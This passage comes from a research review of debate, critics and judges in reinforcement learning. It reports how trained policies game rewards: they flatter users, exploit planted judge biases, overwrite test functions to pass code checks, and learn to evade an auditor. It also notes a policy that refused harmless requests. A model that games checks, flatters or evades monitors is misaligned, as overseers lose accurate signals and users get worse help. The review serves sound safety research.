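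Neither number is right. The first step reaches the end of one arm and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other end then takes three more steps on average, for a total of five. The strong critique correctly identified a case that breaks the formula but made an arithmetic error in showing this. Arcadia Alignment presents the critique as a successful counterexample, and the verdict on the program was correct. But the judge would presumably have found the same bad arithmetic just as convincing if the program had been right, and best-of-$m$ selection would still have favoured the critique.

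A commenter reanalyzed the same data and separated two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques gave a large improvement. Using the same samples to find the most damaging critique added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the judge score an answer several times, each time with a different critique.

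### What the tree costs

With 20 rebuttals to each critique, a full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debaters' model for a single question. Arcadia Alignment puts the cost per question at about $500 for Sonnet 4.6 and $3 for the judge, so full trees for all 28 questions would cost about $14,000. A run of 100 training steps in the Qwen experiment cost about $250 by its researchers' estimate, although it used a smaller, open-weight model.

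The tree can still be worth using because it works with models whose weights an experimenter can't change, and once the samples exist, the experimenter can vary the pressure on each side without generating more. But each extra turn multiplies the number of calls, which makes longer debates impractical.

### Why the results differ

Selecting from 50 samples applies much less optimization pressure than a long training run. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools both the judge and the frozen critic, the chance that one of the 50 answers to a question contains it is about 5%. Even if such an answer wins, the trick becomes no more common on the next question, whereas reinforcement learning would make it more common. DeepMind's policies also transferred their persuasive habits to new problems more easily than their mathematics. The fixed-reward argument is mainly about exploits that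 generalize in this way, which the tree can't produce.

Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the answerer begins to exploit the prompted critic. Some of the accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards at the strongest selection, which hints that this point was near. The team also cites earlier work on reward models in which best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning produced similar curves of accuracy against reward, with reinforcement learning going further along them. It is uncertain whether this similarity holds with two players.

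Best-of-$n$ selection also depends only on how the answers rank. In the small tree, the optimised critic doubled the difference in value between the correct and the wrong answer, but this did not change which answer was selected. During training, a larger difference would stand out more from the noise in the judge's votes, so the answerer could learn faster. Averaging, however, may help less during training, because many updates already average out some of the noise in individual critiques.

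The validator in *RLAC* explains another part of the disagreement. Training against a judge can also reward bluffs, so *RLAC*'s result in favour of co-training with a validator is weak evidence for co-training in debate. It is better evidence that frozen critics are weak, because the policy learned to avoid the frozen critic even though reliable checks backed that critic's objections.

The critics' strength matters too. Sonnet 4.6 is probably much more capable than the 35-billion-parameter judge it advised, but nobody outside DeepMind knows how DeepMind's frozen critics compared with their judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that their two conditions hold before using debate to label rewards on a new kind of question. In a training run, the answers change even when the questions don't, so a frozen critic could pass this check at the start and fail it 500 steps later. Repeating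 the check on a few problems with known answers would show when to replace the critic, and this might take less compute than training one continuously.

No published experiment in which a judge sets the reward compares frozen and co-trained critics over a long run and reports full results for both. The Qwen team wants to add a frozen critic to its experiments but has not reported such a run. In DeepMind's training curves, the critic stopped improving about a quarter of the way through the run and accuracy later held steady, so the critic may have needed to learn how to argue before this judge but not to keep adapting. An experimenter could test this in a third condition by freezing a critic at that point and training a new answerer against it, at the same learning rate as in a judge-only run. If accuracy still held steady, developers could train a critic once and reuse it. If accuracy peaked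 and then fell, the critic would have to keep learning for as long as the answerer does.

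## Flattery and other faults that have no answer key

In most of the training runs described so far, the task had an answer key, so experimenters could see the judge going wrong. Flattery usually has no answer key. Researchers call it sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. An answer key can show that a model is wrong to agree with a user who insists that 7 × 8 is 54, but no key can specify how warmly to review a short story.

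A critic can show that a sum is wrong, but whether praise is flattery is often a matter of degree. If an essay deserves about 5 out of 10, calling it "promising" is fair and calling it "superb" is flattery, but no exact point separates the two, so a judge could treat almost any objection to the wording as a difference of opinion.

The critic and the judge may also share the preference that the policy is exploiting. Developers train most chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tended to choose the more agreeable answer, the models learn to prefer it too, and optimising against that preference can amplify it. An opposing critic earns reward for rejections regardless of its own preference, so training could still teach it to object to flattery. But a frozen judge's preference doesn't change, and the critic still has to get that judge to reject the answer.

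### A flattering review of a weak essay

Suppose a student asks for feedback on an essay in favour of banning cars from a city centre. The essay is fluent, but its only evidence is a story about the writer's own street. The policy writes three reviews. One is all praise, one adds a suggestion about the closing sentence, and a frank one explains that the argument rests on a single anecdote. These invented scores, out of 10, show what might happen:

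| Review | Usefulness to the student | Judge alone | Critique-first judge | Judge with opposing critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All praise | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Praise with a minor suggestion | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Frank | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Without a critique, the judge scores warm reviews higher and ranks the frank one last. The critique-first judge detects that the all-praise review gives the student nothing to work on. But it assesses only the review, not the essay, so a flattering review with one minor suggestion looks balanced. Having the judge list the essay's weaknesses before it reads the review would help, unless it is also too lenient on the essay.

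Simply asking for more reasoning may not help. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that unguided step-by-step reasoning often made models more sycophantic, with performance drops of up to 6.4%. The paper suggests this happened because the reasoning exposed models more to the user's input without giving them a way to evaluate their intermediate steps. Those models were answering users, but a judge also reads the user's request and might be swayed in the same way.

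The opposing critic's one strong argument is that the all-praise review never mentions the essay's lack of evidence. The judge can check this omission by reading the essay, so flattery can contain a checkable fault. The critic makes the same objection to the review with the minor suggestion, but this judge decides that the review does offer criticism and that the right amount is a matter of opinion. The critic then calls the frank review discouraging, and the judge, which favors warmth, deducts two points from it.

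The policy now gets the highest reward by adding a token criticism to its praise. This pre-emption barely helps the student. If the judge treated the missing evidence as decisive, it would rank the frank review first, so the outcome depends on how the judge weighs a fault that everyone can see.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody can measure how much of a score comes from the judge's taste. The June 2026 experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* get round this by adding a known bias to the score:

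$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the score an ordinary judge gives an answer against written criteria. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the total, while the experimenters track the two parts separately. Hacking begins when the total diverges from the clean score and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

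The four chosen biases favored certain words, a particular layout, good wishes to the user, and praise for the answer itself. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Each bias had one run on instruction-following tasks and one on health questions, and hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

| Planted bias | Odds ratio, instructions | Hacking begins, instructions | Odds ratio, health | Hacking begins, health |
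|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | – | Did not occur | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | – | Did not occur |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 0.57 | Step 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Biases with high ratios emerged early, probably because rewarding good answers also rewarded the feature that came with them. Good wishes fit naturally into health advice, and the policy began to exploit them within 70 steps.

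This pattern is a reason to worry about flattery, although none of these features is quite the same as flattering a user's work. Useful feedback often includes some sincere praise, so a judge's bias toward praise could be among the first biases that a policy learns to exploit.

Self-praise took longer to appear but did the most damage. The policy trained on health questions with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 47.4 without a planted bias and 42.8 before training. In the instruction-following runs, self-praise lowered the score on a test of that skill from 33.3 to 23.7. Yet the same policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Self-praise may have raised the scores from that benchmark's judge too.

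The clean score also comes from a language model, so any flattery that raises that score counts as quality. The experiments can therefore show how a known bias grows, but they can't measure the judge's original biases.

### Finding the drift in the logs

The same experiments tested whether a language-model agent could tell from the training logs when hacking began. The agent was given the prompts, answers, total scores and written criteria, but not the planted bias. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the new feature appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it spread. Across the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimate was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the feature spread slowly and the starting point was uncertain.

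Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in all three health runs. Giving one of them the scores did not help it detect any more runs. A single warm answer about someone's health looks normal, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer has turned warm in the same way.

A critic that reads one answer at a time also can't see that the policy has started to write glowing reviews of everything, though it can argue that a particular one is undeserved. An agent that reads the logs can see this, but it reports the problem without changing the reward. Each of the six runs also had only one planted bias, while real judges have several that overlap.

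### Faults that the criteria omit

Detailed written criteria reduce the influence of a judge's own preferences, but they cover only the faults that someone thought to list. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with judges that marked each criterion as met or unmet. A panel of three stronger models from different developers then checked the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for.

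With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A critic much stronger than the judge could still overlook the same kinds of fault.

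Even with the stronger judge, models grading with the criteria preferred the trained policy, while models grading without them preferred the policy from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria mostly rewarded including particular content, so adding text was a good way to satisfy them. If the criteria for an essay review were encouragement, specific strengths and one suggestion, praise with a minor suggestion would meet all three.

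### Training a detector against a hacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the critic's arguments with a detector. They start with a frozen reward model, the kind that outputs only a number, and train two opponents around it. A "Hacker" policy looks for answers that the reward model overrates. An "Auditor" estimates the probability $A$ that an answer earned its score honestly. Apart from a KL penalty, the Hacker's reward is

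$$R + \lambda \log A$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets how much evading detection matters. The logarithm is about −0.1 when $A$ is 0.9 and −2.3 when $A$ is 0.1, so the Hacker does best with answers that score highly and look honest to the Auditor.

The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which the score is computed. It learns from honest answers that people preferred and from a selection of the Hacker's answers. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues select likely exploits by

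$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

Each prompt comes with an answer that people preferred and one they rejected. $G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. If those two score 2 and 1 and the Hacker's answer scores 4, $G$ is 2. $C$ compares directions in the activations, and is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does. In this example, if $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is 0.2 and the answer is probably good. If $C$ is 0.1 instead, $S$ is 1.8, which suggests that something other than quality raised the score.

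After this contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward

$$R \times A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained reward model" means the Hacker's answers were used to improve the reward model, without an Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
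|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy and length with little or no loss of usefulness. It also removed most of the cheating on code.

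Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, so this test has an answer key. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which a model gives up its answers combines two things, how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, and that training after the initial phase changes firmness far more. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect changes in firmness rather than in the tendency to defer to the user. None of the measures covers praise for weak work.

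### A probability instead of an argument

The Auditor lowers the reward directly rather than by persuading a judge, so capitals and invented quotations would not make it more effective. But it gives no reasons. If it assigned a probability of 0.2 to a review of the student's essay, nobody could check whether it had detected flattery or an unusual writing style. When a critic points out missing evidence, the judge can check whether that evidence is missing.

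Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 honest answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored highly. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for the honest answers and 0.21 for the exploits, compared with 0.78 and 0.34 for GPT-4, which read only the text. The activations seem to contain information that a reader of the text would miss. However, the honest answers came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples, and the Hacker wrote the exploits, so the Auditor may have told them apart partly by authorship.

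The detector also needs access to the reward model's internals, whereas a critic needs only the answer. Because the Auditor is frozen while the new policy trains, the gated reward is another fixed target. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. That is plausible for exploits similar to the Hacker's, but the policy may find others in a long enough run.

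### From one kind of fault to another

If guards carried over between tasks, developers could build them on code and mathematics, where errors are measurable, and then use them against flattery. Beigi and colleagues tested this by training an Auditor in one domain and using it in another. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor ranks a random honest answer above a random exploit. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

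Transfer between sycophancy and length gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to the results within a single domain. Transfer to or from code gave only 0.55 to 0.62. When used in training, an Auditor that had learned from length cut the sycophancy rate from 72.4% to 42.1%, while one that had learned from code cut it to 54.8%.

The drop in sycophancy with the code Auditor may have little to do with detecting it. In a separate test, an Auditor trained on random examples of exploits had an average AUC of only 0.58, yet it cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.2%. A poor detector that scales rewards up and down may weaken training in general, including the part that teaches sycophancy. If so, helpfulness should fall as well. Comparing helpfulness under the two Auditors would help show whether the code Auditor had learned anything relevant.

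Training a Hacker only to game coding tasks also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training never rewarded sycophancy.

### Monitors for a clear-cut exploit

A December 2025 benchmark of monitors used a flaw much easier to define than flattery. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to programming problems and could earn full reward by overwriting the function that tested them. Without a monitor, it learned to do this within about 100 steps and afterwards cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems. A perfect monitor that penalised every case of cheating brought the rate to about zero.

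Imperfect monitors often worked too. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a monitor, was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalizing each flagged answer still protected against cheating, though the policy learned less about programming. When the experimenters discarded flagged answers instead, two of the three runs ended in cheating.

This tolerance for false alarms probably doesn't extend to flattery. Honest programs that weren't wrongly flagged still earned their reward from real tests, so the policy had a reliable signal to learn from. With flattery, the only other signal would be the judge's subjective scores, so a monitor that flagged nearly all flattery but also much deserved praise might teach the policy to be harsh with everyone.

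The size of the penalty is also easier to set for code. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The penalty was 3, so a policy that cheated and escaped detection 10% of the time earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

That is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and cheating spread in one run with a 90% accurate monitor. Any penalty above about 3.3 would have made cheating worse than failing. A developer doing the same calculation for flattery would need to know how much extra reward the judge gives it and how often the monitor misses it, and there is no answer key for measuring either.

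### Kimi K2's critic

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a large model whose developers rely on transfer from checkable tasks to subjective ones. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers in pairs, using written criteria, some of which are intended to prevent reward hacking. The developers call the model in this role a critic, but it is a judge in the sense used here because its rankings set the reward.

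The developers keep updating this judge during the run, using the policy's answers to problems that have verifiable results. They say this grounds its subjective judgements and adjusts its standards as the policy changes. Practice at spotting false claims in solutions could plausibly help the judge spot them in essays, but it is less clear that such practice would help it decide whether a review is too kind. Training made Whitehouse and colleagues' larger J1 judge much better on questions with a known result but hardly any better at predicting people's preferences.

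The report's account of the method doesn't compare it with a judge that skipped these updates, so their effect on subjective tasks is unknown. Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, but that benchmark can reward bad answers. Liu and colleagues' policy that refused harmless requests scored even higher on the same section, although the settings may have differed. Kimi K2 also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on people's votes, but people like flattery too, so the ranking doesn't show that the model avoids it.

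### The missing experiment

Kenton and colleagues doubt that their debate results will carry over easily to subjective tasks. These tasks have no objective fact to check arguments against, they write, so a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or sycophantic. DeepMind's standard judge could expose a bluff in mathematics by redoing the algebra, but it has no equivalent way to determine whether a review is too harsh.

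A search found no experiments that train a policy against a critic and measure the effect on flattery. The nearest is *ReCrit* (2026), which trains a model to respond well to criticism of its answers to science questions. The reward distinguishes four outcomes: correcting a wrong answer, keeping a wrong one, keeping a right one, and abandoning a right one, which is counted as sycophancy. Training improved accuracy after criticism, mainly because the model made more good changes than bad ones. This is relevant to debates with a rebuttal, where an answerer could give in to a false objection, but it doesn't show whether a critic can stop a policy from flattering users.

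*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) studies sycophancy in its simplest form. A model checks a user's one-digit sum and receives a reward of 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong one, or $s$ for agreeing with it. During training, $s$ varies between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a mistake sometimes earns more reward than pointing it out. The model also sees a label indicating how suggestible the evaluator is, and the experiment tests whether labelling the evaluator as strict makes the trained model more honest. The experiment has no critic, but an experimenter could add one and measure how large $s$ has to be before the critic fails.

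Feedback on essays would be a more realistic test. Experimenters could plant a serious weakness in each essay, as OpenAI's researchers did with summaries and code, and count how often the policy's review mentions it. They could also submit the same essay twice, once with a note saying the user is proud of it and once with a note saying a stranger wrote it. Any difference in the verdict would reveal flattery without anyone having to decide what the essay deserves. Both measures are necessary, because a policy that praised every essay equally would show no difference between the two notes. A policy that criticised everything would mention most of the planted faults, but adding some strong essays with no planted fault would catch it.
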